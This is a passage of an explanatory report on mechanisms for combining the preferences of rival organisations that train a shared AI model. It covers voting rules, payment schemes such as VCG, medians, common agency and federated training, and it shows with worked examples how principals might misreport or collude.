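Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple program that follows this rule while moving around a grid. One principal believed every move would succeed, and the other believed a fifth of moves would fail. The two wanted it to reach different goals. The program first headed for the second principal's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards the first principal's, and the second principal's estimate of its future reward fell sharply. In another run, the first move failed. The first principal had thought that impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero, and no later success could restore it.

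Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch (2017) argues in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties will fall back on separate systems if sharing is not attractive enough. An insurer that has lost most of its weight could leave for a separate system.

One answer is to keep the bet small enough that the loser has no reason to leave. Suppose the colour of the first cake settles the bet, many more cakes follow, and either party could get 15 per cake by leaving. The robot could give the winner the whole cake a quarter of the time and split it otherwise. The loser then averages 15, the same as from leaving, and the winner averages 22.5. Before the bet, each party expects 21.75, which is only a quarter of the way from the 20 they would get by always splitting to the 27 they would expect from betting every cake. Rivals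 with good alternatives to sharing can therefore agree only on small shifts in weight.

The theorem also assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs and fix the policy in advance. Rivals who keep updating a shared model retain some control over it, a case that Critch and Russell leave to future work, so their result is more useful for designing an agreement than for carrying one out.

### Compensating past losers

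Perpetual voting rules take account of who won earlier decisions. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) compares eight of them. Under one, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1, and the option with the most weight behind it wins. The winning side then loses a total weight of n, the number of voters, split equally among its members, and every voter gains 1. Voters whose weight is zero or less don't count until it rises above zero.

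In this example the hospital group and the patients' association always support one kind of update, and the insurer always supports another:

| Round | Hospital group's weight | Patients' association's weight | Insurer's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hospital group and patients' association |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Insurer |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Hospital group and patients' association |
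| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hospital group and patients' association |

The weights return to their starting values after three rounds, so the insurer wins one decision in three. Of the eight rules, only Perpetual Consensus passed all three of Lackner's tests. It gives proportional results in simple cases like this one, keeps unanimous decisions from affecting later ones, and limits how long a voter can go without a win. Such limits can still allow long losing streaks. With n principals, a rule called Perpetual Reset guarantees only that nobody loses 2n − 2 times in a row, which is 4 times for three principals but 38 for twenty.

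Proportionality can reduce the total number of approvals, counting each principal's separately. In the table, the total is five every three rounds, compared with six if the majority always won. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large this loss can be in the worst case. If the rule only has to give every sufficiently large and united group at least one win, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With stronger guarantees, the loss can remain substantial over many rounds, especially with many voters.

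Chandak and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how reward models might vote on behalf of organisations. They trained a separate model on each country's answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, then had the models vote on new dilemmas. Proportional voting rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries than a single model trained on everybody's answers, except where the countries already largely agreed.

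These rules have two weaknesses for a shared model. They count every win equally, so the insurer could use up its turn on the format of discharge letters and then lose on treatments. They also reward a principal for pretending to lose. If an update the insurer wants is certain to pass, the insurer can vote against it and gain weight for the next vote. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, prove that this trick can work against every rule in two broad families except the one that maximises total approvals. In their simulations, the trick helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of ending up worse off was significant.

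### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes let principals show which updates matter most to them. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes giving each committee member one vote per meeting, to use or save. In the simplest case, with two voters, two meetings and stakes spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter should use the first vote only if the stakes are at least 0.5.

The scheme can help even a permanent minority. In the example with 55 and 45 people, suppose everybody has three votes to cast across the three issues. The minority can put all 135 of its votes on the third issue. To beat them, the majority would have to put 136 of its 165 votes on the issue it cares about least. In laboratory experiments, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman found that people often chose the wrong number of votes but still cast more when the stakes were higher, which was enough to bring the results close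 to the theory. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) uses data from student elections to estimate the effect of one bonus vote. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, total welfare rose in 85% to 95% of cases.

These were one-off proposals with a yes-or-no answer. A steward who sets the agenda for a shared model could make a principal use up its saved influence by splitting one important update into five smaller ones, so the principals should agree in advance on what counts as a single update.

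### Rotating turns and collecting batches

Rotating the order in which principals train the model can even out the advantage of going last. If each of four principals takes each position once over four cycles, each one's share of influence averages 25% over those cycles. At any moment, though, users still get a model that leans towards whoever trained it last.

Moving the first principal to the back after each cycle is a poor way to rotate. It produces the orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3, in which principal 2 trains directly after principal 1 in three cycles out of four. This is a problem because some kinds of training damage the effects of earlier training far more than others do. The orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 are fairer. Every principal still takes every position once, and within the cycles each trains directly after each of the others exactly once.

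Random orders even out voters' influence only in the long run. In Lackner's simulations of 20 voters making 20 decisions, a rule under which voters took turns in random order to narrow down the options gave less proportional results than most of the perpetual rules.

With batches, the steward collects updates for, say, a month and decides on them together. Nobody goes first, and the steward can balance one update against another. Lackner and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and four issues. On every issue, 66 voters want option a, 33 want b and one wants c. Maximising total approvals selects a on all four issues. Proportional approval voting, which counts a voter's second win as half a win and the third as a third, selects a on three issues and b on one. A rule that helps the worst-off voters first selects a on two issues, b on one and c on one, so the single voter who wants c decides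 one of the four issues.

Knowing all the preferences in advance also allows stronger guarantees. The best round-by-round rule that Chandak and colleagues found ensures that a united group gets a proportional share of wins, but those wins may be split among its members. With all the preferences known, proportional approval voting ensures that at least one member gets the whole share.

Deciding in batches causes delay, and a correction to dangerous medical advice can't wait until the end of the month. But once the steward allows exceptions, principals have a reason to call their own updates urgent. Successive batches can also favour the same principals. A sensible default is to decide in batches, carry forward a record of which principals won before, and keep a fast route for safety fixes only.

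### Newcomers and changed minds

| Method | A new principal | A principal that changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that follow forecasts | Must negotiate a starting weight without a track record | Remains bound by bets it has already lost |
| Perpetual voting | Depends heavily on its starting weight | Votes for its new view at once, but has already paid for wins it now regrets |
| Storable votes | Starts with one vote while others may have savings | Can spend saved votes on a reversal |
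| Rotation | Joins the next cycle and makes everyone's turns rarer | Waits for its next turn |
| Batches | Joins the next batch | Can revise its request until the batch closes |

Lackner leaves open how perpetual rules should treat newcomers and voters who abstain. Under Perpetual PAV, a voter with n past wins has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so a newcomer has as much weight as ten established principals with nine wins each combined. Perpetual Consensus handles newcomers better, because its weights always average 1 and a newcomer that starts at 1 has average influence. The steward would still have to stop a principal with a negative weight from leaving and rejoining under another name.

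Storable votes create the opposite problem, since established principals could save enough votes to overwhelm a newcomer. A cap on savings would limit this. Casella's scheme at least forbids borrowing votes, partly so that current members can't use up their successors' power.

Principals may also miss decisions. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, found that absences led to longer losing streaks and less equal influence under perpetual voting rules. These effects were mostly reversed when each absent voter was replaced by a model trained on that voter's preferences. A principal's reward model could vote for an absent principal in the same way, if the principal updates it after changing its mind.

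### Lock-in

Early updates can keep an advantage even if the principals share later influence fairly. One cause is the penalty for drifting from a starting model. If the steward resets the starting model to the latest version every round, the same rewards count again each time.

In the earlier example with a penalty strength of 0.1, one round of training on the average reward made the adviser recommend the costly treatment (T) 51% of the time. After ten rounds, this rises to 97%, even though nobody's scores have changed. Suppose the principals then agree to give the insurer half the weight, which makes the cheaper treatment (C) the best answer. The answer that sets out both options (B) becomes more common than T after four more rounds, but C doesn't become as common as B until the fortieth. If the steward had instead retrained the original model on the new rewards, C would have been the most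 common answer after one round, at 48%.

That calculation assumes perfect training, and real training could be slower still. By the tenth round the adviser gives C only about once in 640,000 answers, so a method that learns from the model's own answers might never sample C and so never reward it. Returning to the original model takes more computation, but it stops early principals from gaining influence just by joining earlier.

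Early updates also affect which evidence the principals collect. If the adviser mostly recommends the costly treatment, clinics will record many outcomes for it and few for the cheaper one. The hospital group can then show that its forecasts about the costly treatment were accurate, while the insurer has little chance to do the same for the cheaper one. Data from outside trials would make the comparison between their forecasts fairer.

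Tests can have a similar effect. If the first principals write a test that marks down any answer recommending the cheaper treatment, the insurer's later updates will fail it however good they are. The steward could make tests on disputed questions expire unless the current principals renew them, and reserve permanent tests for severe harms.

Finally, people may come to prefer the answers they are used to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as what happens when feedback loops, here between language models and their users, entrench confident false beliefs across a population. In WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, the paper finds that conceptual diversity fell, and that the drops coincided with releases of new model versions. It treats this as partial support for the hypothesis, but other things may have changed at the same time, so the evidence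 is weaker than the arithmetic of repeated training. A steward can guard against the problem by collecting some preferences from people who haven't used the adviser.

Some resistance to change is useful because doctors and patients need advice that doesn't swing every month. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024) studies a similar tension in committee elections, where voters' preferences change but replacing many members at once is undesirable. The steward could limit how fast the shared model changes without limiting how far it can eventually change. If each monthly update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the adviser's current behaviour and what the principals now want, about two-thirds of the original gap will be closed after ten months.

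## What if an organisation exaggerates or misreports what it wants?

Every rule for combining rewards relies on what the principals tell the steward, and a principal can gain by misreporting. When the steward averages honest scores, the medical adviser recommends the costly treatment (T), which is worth nothing to the insurer. Suppose the insurer reports 1.0 instead of 0.5 for setting out both options (B). The average for B rises to 0.667, above T's 0.533, so the adviser sets out both options instead. The insurer's true reward rises from 0 to 0.5, while the hospital group loses 0.5 and the patients' association loses 0.1.

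The hospital group can retaliate by reporting 0 for B. That lowers B's average back to 0.5, so T wins again. The adviser now behaves as it would if everyone had been honest, but the steward can no longer see that the hospital group finds B half as good as its favourite.

Under rules that protect the worst-off principal, an organisation can gain from a different lie. If the insurer scored T at 0.1 instead of 0, B would still win under both the minimum and the Nash product. The hospital group could then get T by reporting 0 for B, because a zero works as a veto under either rule.

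### Lies that need no inside knowledge

The insurer's lie could have backfired if the cheaper treatment (C) had been about to win, because overstating B might have stopped the insurer from getting its favourite answer. Other lies are safer. Sun and colleagues study a steward that maximises the sum of the groups' valuations minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They limit the size of reported scores, so a group can't just multiply its scores by ten. Even so, they prove that a group can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the others report, provided that it gives every answer some value and isn't indifferent between them.

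The patients' association, for example, could report 0 instead of 0.3 for C. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, this cuts the probability of C from 13% to 5% and raises the association's true valuation from 0.524 to 0.544. The association gains by lying even though the model already gives its favourite answer more often than any other answer. A group whose lowest score is zero can't lie in this way, but Sun and colleagues show that it can very probably gain from some other lie.

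The incentive remains when labellers give comparisons instead of scores. Pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that this gives labellers a reason to misreport. In the earlier example, three labellers ranked the answers T, B, C and two ranked them B, C, T, so B won 70% of its comparisons and T won 60%. If the three pretend to rank B last, B's share falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and T wins with 60%.

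Labellers can also exaggerate by being too consistent, because training treats consistent choices as a sign of a strong preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in ordinary pooled training, a labeller always benefits from acting as though their preferences were stronger than they are, and that exaggerating more always benefits them more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the incentive to lie disappears once every labeller always chooses the answer it prefers. They assume a model that picks each of two answers about as often as the labellers did, so a false vote on one pair only makes the model worse on that pair. The incentive remains in the Borda example because the steward trains the model to give the top-ranked answer, which means a false vote between B and C can help T. A steward that trains hard towards the highest reward therefore creates a stronger incentive to lie about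 rankings.

### Charging principals for their influence

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments charge each principal for the loss it causes the others, so each does best by reporting truthfully what it wants. Without the insurer, the steward would choose T, which is worth 1.6 in total to the hospital group and the patients' association. If the insurer's report changes the choice to B, which is worth only 1.0 to them, the insurer must pay the difference of 0.6.

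| Answer chosen | Insurer's true reward | Insurer's payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.4 |

Lying about B now leaves the insurer at −0.1, compared with 0 if it reports honestly. No principal can gain by lying, because its net result after the payment equals its own true reward plus the others' reported rewards, minus an amount it can't affect. The steward maximises the sum of the reported rewards, so when a principal reports honestly, the steward also maximises that principal's net result.

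Honest principals sometimes pay too. Without the hospital group, the steward would choose C, which is worth 1.2 to the other two principals, compared with 0.6 for T. The hospital group therefore pays the difference, 0.6, to get T, and has a net gain of 0.4.

Training a model differs from choosing one answer, because each report shifts the probabilities a little. Sun and colleagues adapt the payment by including the drift penalty in the calculation of what the others lose. In the medical example, again with a penalty of 0.1 on the average reward, their rule gives these results for the insurer:

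| Insurer's report for B | Valuation of the trained model | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.301 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.352 | 0.070 |

Under this rule, a group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other groups report, and an honest group never ends up below zero. Groups also gain nothing by exaggerating their size. The rule doesn't work for the minimum or the Nash product, because the steward can't split those objectives into one principal's share and everyone else's.

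A steward has little freedom to choose a payment scheme that charges less. For the common kinds of drift penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any two payment schemes that make honesty a group's best choice can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. Small errors in the reward model used for training give a group little reason to lie. If that model differs from the reported one by at most ε on any answer, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. For a group of five and errors of up to 0.01, the maximum gain is 0.1.

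Sun and colleagues tested the rule with Llama-2-7B on two tasks. In the first, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. The researchers tried two lies: overstating a group's size, and subtracting part of the other group's reward from its own. Both lies raised the lying group's valuation, but in every case the payments more than cancelled the gain.

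The experiment is stronger evidence that organisations can gain by lying when there are no payments than that payments remove the incentive to lie. To save computation, the steward chose from a fixed set of merged models, and it was already proven that honesty is the best strategy in that case with payments. The groups were also reward models with invented sizes, so no organisation had to decide whether to lie.

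### The price of VCG

To calculate a group's payment, the steward must know which model it would have trained without that group. This takes one extra training run per group, so ten groups require eleven runs instead of one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The steward can compare the final model only with versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training. But each group's report affects those versions, so a group might find a way to gain by lying. Alternatively, the steward can do the extra runs but stop them early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, although a payment can be negative, meaning the steward owes the group money.

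Another difficulty is that the payments require every principal to express its rewards in money, and an organisation with a small budget will express the same concern as a smaller sum. If a patients' association can offer only a few thousand pounds to prevent a harm that an insurer would pay millions to allow, the insurer will win and pay very little. VCG ensures that principals state honestly what they would pay, but that is a poor measure of what matters to patients.

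The steward also can't hand the money back. Suppose it passed the hospital group's 0.6 to the insurer as compensation. The insurer could then report 1.0 instead of 0.9 for C, which would make the hospital group appear to harm the others more and raise the compensation to 0.7 without changing the adviser's answer. So the money has to go somewhere that no principal can influence through its report.

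Two principals can also avoid the payments by colluding. If the insurer and the patients' association both report 1.0 for B and 0 for T, B wins by so much that removing either of them would not change the result, so neither pays anything. The insurer gains 0.5 and the association loses 0.1, so a secret transfer of 0.2 from the insurer to the association leaves both better off at the hospital group's expense. Rivals in a small industry, who already know one another, could plausibly arrange this.

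The payments also don't protect anyone outside the agreement. If all three principals want the adviser to tell patients to stock up on a scarce medicine, none of them imposes a loss on another, so none of them pays anything.

### Honesty without payments

Many organisations would refuse to pay rivals or a steward for influence over a model, so a rule without payments would be more practical. But if such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no organisation can gain by misreporting what it wants, it may have to ignore most of what the organisations want.

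*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily one person can distort ordinary training. In its example, answers have two features, which could be practical detail and honesty about risk. One labeller values only detail, and the other values only honesty. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, while answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on honesty. When both labellers report truthfully, X wins with a total value of 1 to Y's 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike honesty as much as they like detail, X's reported total falls to 0.5 and Y wins.

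The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one method of maximising total reward, a single strategic labeller can reduce the result from nearly the best possible to nearly nothing by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. For instance, an insurer might claim to care greatly about a phrase that appears mostly in answers recommending the cheaper treatment. A steward who audited only the claims about treatments would miss this false claim.

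Making the rule strategyproof can produce a worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. They turn the training problem into an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With three principals, a rule that always follows the hospital group might pick an answer worth 1 to the hospital group and 0 to the others, even if another answer is worth almost 1 to all three. A rule restricted to two options does even worse if both are nearly worthless.

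Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying a randomly chosen labeller is strategyproof, meaning that no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case over all possible preferences, this rule can lose almost all the achievable gain over choosing answers at random. This happens when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly wants the opposite. Real disagreements may be milder. On four sets of real human preferences, covering kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and self-driving cars, the rule lost only a limited part of that gain. Rival organisations with unusually intense interests could come closer to the worst case.

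### Medians

Taking a median limits exaggeration because moving an extreme value further out doesn't change the middle one. Suppose the three principals disagree only about how long a safety warning should be, and each wants it as close as possible to its own ideal of 20, 60 or 100 words. The average and the median are both 60. The principal that wants 100 could raise the average to 100 by claiming to want 220, but no claim above 60 would change the median.

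The same idea keeps the insurer's original lie from working. If the steward takes the median of the three scores for each answer, T gets 0.6, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3, so T wins. When the insurer reports 1.0 for B, the scores for B are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the median stays at 0.5. No false report by the insurer can change the result in this example.

But this doesn't hold in general. If the hospital group scored B at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the median for B would still be 0.5 when everyone reports honestly, and T would still win. The insurer could then report 1.0 for B, which would raise the median to 0.7 and make B the winner. Using the median guards against misreporting when the choice is a single number between two extremes, but a model chooses among many answers, and a principal that cannot get its favourite can still raise the median score of its second choice.

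The median also doesn't reflect the strength of a minority's preferences. In the earlier example of the small kidney charity, the median score is 0.5 with the charity's life-saving warning and 0.6 without it, so the adviser leaves the warning out. A steward can't easily tell whether a principal is desperate or only pretending to be, and the median gives no extra weight to either.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to reward training. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

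1. For each labeller, estimate how much weight it places on each feature of an answer, and work out a range of plausible values around the estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across the labellers. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Judge every possible policy by the lowest value it could have within that range, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

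The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change which labeller is in the middle. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each labeller's comparisons must also cover everything the model might do, since a liar could try to push the model towards any of it.

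The guarantee also assumes that every labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. With perfect estimates, the second assumption reduces the method to a majority vote on whether answers should have more or less of each feature. A labeller can't gain from a false vote, because its vote on one feature, such as detail, doesn't affect another, such as honesty. The guarantee fails in the example with X and Y because the features are tied together, and answers can only become more detailed by becoming less honest. The features are also tied together in the choice between T, C and B, because recommending one treatment more often means recommending the others less often.

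The method also works better with many labellers than with a few rival organisations. Part of its loss relative to the best policy shrinks only as the number of labellers grows, because the median of a large sample tends to be close to the average. Three organisations are too few for that. If their weights on a feature are −0.1, −0.1 and 1, the median is −0.1 and the average is about +0.27, so using the median would push the model in the opposite direction from using the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved these results but did not test the method on a language model.

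A steward that trains the model repeatedly can also reward honesty with future influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) treats feedback as a game over many rounds. It calls a mechanism truthful if honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment than they could by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of this sort, by Hao and Duan, designed to identify the most accurate labeller and adjust labellers' weights accordingly. This could work for factual forecasts but not for disagreements about values, which no outcome can settle.

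### Influencing the steward directly

A principal that can pay the steward can influence it without lying. The insurer might offer the steward a bonus for every month in which the adviser's recommendations cost less. Economists call it common agency when several principals independently try to influence one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two forms. In delegated agency, the principals choose to give one agent the right to decide, as when three organisations hire a steward together. In intrinsic agency, the agent has that right anyway, like a regulator or a developer whose model everybody already depends on.

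In their model, each principal promises payments that depend on results, and none of them can see what the agent does. Together, the principals pay only the minimum needed to get the agent to do what it ends up doing. Any principal can set the total payment by adjusting its own offer to offset the others', so if the total were higher than necessary, any one of them would gain by lowering it.

The principals may still pay for the wrong action. If the steward cares only about its average income, separate offers can lead to the same action as full cooperation. If the steward dislikes both risk and effort, and its effort is hard to observe, separate offers generally lead to a different action. Under some further conditions, the steward then makes too little effort, because each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the benefit of extra effort against the full extra cost of paying for it. A shared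 model may not get thorough safety testing, for example, because every principal benefits from the testing but would prefer the others to fund it.

Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the principals make their offers to an intermediary, and that only the intermediary deal with the agent. This works only if the principals can't reach the agent themselves, a condition that also matters for VCG. An insurer facing a charge of 0.6 for changing the adviser's answer might find it cheaper to offer the steward's staff 0.2 to change it quietly. So before relying on any payment rule, the principals should ban private offers and open the steward's training records to every principal.

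Later work gives more reasons not to count on competing offers to produce a good compromise. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) gives an example in which the agent is indifferent between several outcomes and no way of breaking the tie satisfies all the principals, so their offers never settle. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (2020) shows that offers can settle on an inefficient outcome when principals are affected by one another's bids. Direct reporting also becomes less reliable. With a single principal, economists can usually consider only rules under which the agent reports its private information directly. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) explains that this shortcut fails with several principals, because the agent also knows what the others have offered.

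*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The principals are reward models for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. As the model writes each token, every principal offers an incentive for the tokens it prefers, up to a cap set by its reward and a weight the user chooses. The principal's payoff is the value it gets minus the incentive it offers. Chen and colleagues prove that these offers lead to a single equilibrium. With Alpaca-7B, the method scored 261 on a measure of how good its range of compromises is, compared with 114 for the best alternative. With three objectives and a different model, it led by only 7.26 to 7.17.

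The method doesn't protect against dishonest organisations. It takes the reward models as given, and the equilibrium depends on their weighted sum. An organisation that supplied inflated scores would therefore pull the model towards its favourite answers, much as it would under averaging.

### Principals that want their rivals to do badly

VCG and the median assume that each organisation cares only about how well the model serves its own goals. But an organisation may also gain when a competitor's model gets worse. If everybody uses the same hosted model, sabotage harms the saboteur too, unless it has a better model to use instead. In federated learning, a saboteur often has one, because it can keep a private copy of the model and correct the errors it introduced.

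*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation, starting with a simple task in which the parties pool their data to estimate an average. Suppose the true relapse rate is 12%, and three organisations estimate it at 10%, 12% and 14%. If they all report honestly, the average is exactly right. But if the insurer, whose estimate is 14%, adds 30 points and reports 44%, the average becomes 22% and the other two are badly misled. The insurer knows that its extra 30 points raised the average by 10, so it subtracts 10 and recovers the right answer.

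In Dorner and colleagues' model, each party adds random noise, which can be as simple as hiding part of its data. A party's reward rises with its rivals' errors and falls with its own. They prove that without some penalty, no stable outcome exists with a finite amount of noise. As long as a party uses the shared estimate at all, its rivals gain by distorting it further, so collaboration becomes useless.

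Their remedy is to fine each party in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average report, and to share the fines among the others. With three parties, the fine per squared point must be more than a third of what a party gains from each squared point of its rivals' error. At a rate of one half, the insurer in the example would pay a net 1 if it reported honestly and 181 if it reported 44%. The false report would raise its rivals' squared error by only 100. With ten parties, a rate just above 1/80 is enough, because each party has less effect on the average. When everybody is honest, the fines cancel out on average.

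If the parties can't exchange money, the steward can send a noisier estimate to anyone whose report looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues found a gap in this version while using a language model to help formalise their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A party that ignores the shared estimate loses nothing by receiving a bad one, so it can add unlimited noise to its reports. Cutting off access therefore deters only organisations that need the shared model, and an organisation with a good model of its own could join purely to do damage. It's also hard to give one organisation a worse version of a model that all of them use through the same service.

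Dorner and colleagues tested the fines on two small neural networks, one that recognised handwriting and one that judged the sentiment of tweets. A third of the participants added noise to their updates. With a large enough fine, adding almost no noise was the most profitable choice in both tasks. In the handwriting task, heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042, while nine in ten participants in an entirely honest group paid less than 0.006. Without fines, taking the median of the updates instead of the average wasn't enough, because saboteurs could do as much harm by adding more noise. The participants were simulated and cheated in a fixed way. A targeted change to a large language model could be much harder to spot, so the steward would also need to test the updates.

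The fines have a more basic limitation when organisations have conflicting goals, because they are based on distance from the average, which is a reasonable sign of dishonesty only if everyone is measuring the same thing. The insurer's honest score for T is 0, far from the others' 1.0 and 0.6, so this scheme would fine it for disagreeing. Even on factual questions, an honest hospital with unusual patients would pay larger fines than its neighbours. Dorner and colleagues warn that such participants might stay away, even though their data may be especially valuable.

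A steward could use the fines for factual reports, such as relapse rates, and VCG payments for preferences. The fines are based on peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict or match other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the ways to elicit honest answers when nobody can immediately observe the truth. The evidence from people is mixed. Dorner and colleagues cite one study in which peer prediction produced forecasts about as accurate as payment based on the real outcome, and another in which raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty would also have been stable. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this. If two of three principals agreed to report a relapse rate of 20% when the true rate was 12%, the honest one would be furthest from the average and pay the fine.

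## What has joint training by separate organisations shown?

Organisations that train a model together usually keep their data to themselves. Each sends the steward either weight changes or scores for the model's answers. Researchers have tested the scoring approach with simulated groups that hold different opinions, and drug companies have exchanged weight changes to build models they all use.

### Averaging the weights

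Google researchers introduced repeated merging in 2017 under the name federated averaging. Each party trains its copy for several steps before the steward averages the results. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) note in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that waiting several steps between averages reduces communication but lowers model performance.

If every party took only one training step, averaging their changes would be the same as taking one step on their average loss. With more steps, each copy moves towards the weights that suit its owner best, and the steward averages the resulting weights.

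Suppose a single weight, x, sets how readily the medical adviser recommends the costly treatment. The hospital group's loss is (x − 1)² and the insurer's is 4x², so the insurer loses more when x is far from its ideal. Their combined loss is lowest at x = 0.2. With a step size of 0.05, repeated averaging has these results:

| Steps between averages | Final value of x | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
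| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| As many as each party needs to reach its ideal | 0.50 | 1.25 |

When the steward averages after every step, the insurer's stronger preference affects the result, because a steeper loss produces a larger step. When both parties instead train until they reach their ideals, the steward averages 0 and 1 regardless of how strong their preferences are.

A party can also gain influence by training for longer than its rivals. If the hospital group ran ten steps in each round and the insurer ran one, x would settle at 0.62. The steward should therefore fix the number of steps and limit the size of the changes, since it can't watch training on a principal's own computers. Newer methods such as DiLoCo, which Apheris has tested on the protein model OpenFold3, let parties average even less often. This reduces communication but could make the outcome worse for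 parties that disagree.

If both losses had been lowest at the same value of x, the shared weight would have settled there no matter how long either party trained. Federated averaging therefore suits rivals who want the same predictions much better than it suits rivals like the hospital group and the insurer.

### Sending scores instead

The steward can also do all the training, as it does with reported reward models, but let each principal score the shared model's answers privately instead of handing over a reward model. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) use this form of RLHF, which keeps the preference data with the principals, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*.

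Sending scores takes far less data than sending weight updates. A score is a single number for each answer. Apheris puts one company's weight update for OpenFold3 at about 2 GB, and each company had to send one every few minutes.

Weight updates can also reveal the data used to produce them. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who sees one company's update can tell, with more than 90% accuracy, whether that company trained on a particular molecule. Scores expose training records less directly, but they still reveal what a principal wants. A steward could work out the insurer's price limits by asking it to score recommendations for increasingly expensive treatments.

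To prevent attacks on their data, principals can encrypt their updates so that the steward learns at most the total. But then the steward can't apply the minimum or the Nash product, because both require knowing each principal's valuation. It also can't charge principals for their influence, because it doesn't know how each one changed the weights. If principals submit scores instead, the steward can still use all of these rules.

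However, scores are harder to audit than a complete reward model, because the steward sees only a principal's scores for what the shared model happened to write, and the principal can change its standards between rounds.

### Countries as principals

Srewa and colleagues tested reward scores using countries in place of organisations. They took 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, including one on whether Germany has too much or too little influence in the European Union. The model, Gemma-2-2B, had to predict how popular each answer would be or rank the answers by popularity. The prompt didn't name a country, so a single response had to suit all of them, as in the dispute over what to tell the patient. Each country's score measured how closely the response matched its people's views.

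They compared the average, the minimum and the maximum with an adaptive rule, which works as follows:

1. Keep a record of how well the model has served each group. After every round, the new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average score.
2. Give each group a weight proportional to e^((1 − record)/0.1). A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.
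3. Multiply each group's score for an answer by its weight, and combine the results with a formula adapted from Park and colleagues' family of rules.
4. If the groups' scores are already nearly equal, ignore the weights and use the plain average.

Three groups with records of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for example, would get weights of about 21%, 21% and 58%.

The choice of rule made little difference in most comparisons. In one set of runs, the average distance between the predicted and target popularity of the answers was 0.05 under the average, minimum and adaptive rules and 0.03 under the maximum rule, where 0 is perfect. For the worst-served country, the distance was 0.06 under the first three rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule.

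The fourth step probably explains why the average and the adaptive rule did equally well. The steward applied the adaptive weights only when a fairness index was below 0.9. The index is 1 when all groups give the same score and falls as their scores spread out. In the runs that rewarded small distances, it was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive rule would have been the same as the plain average almost throughout.

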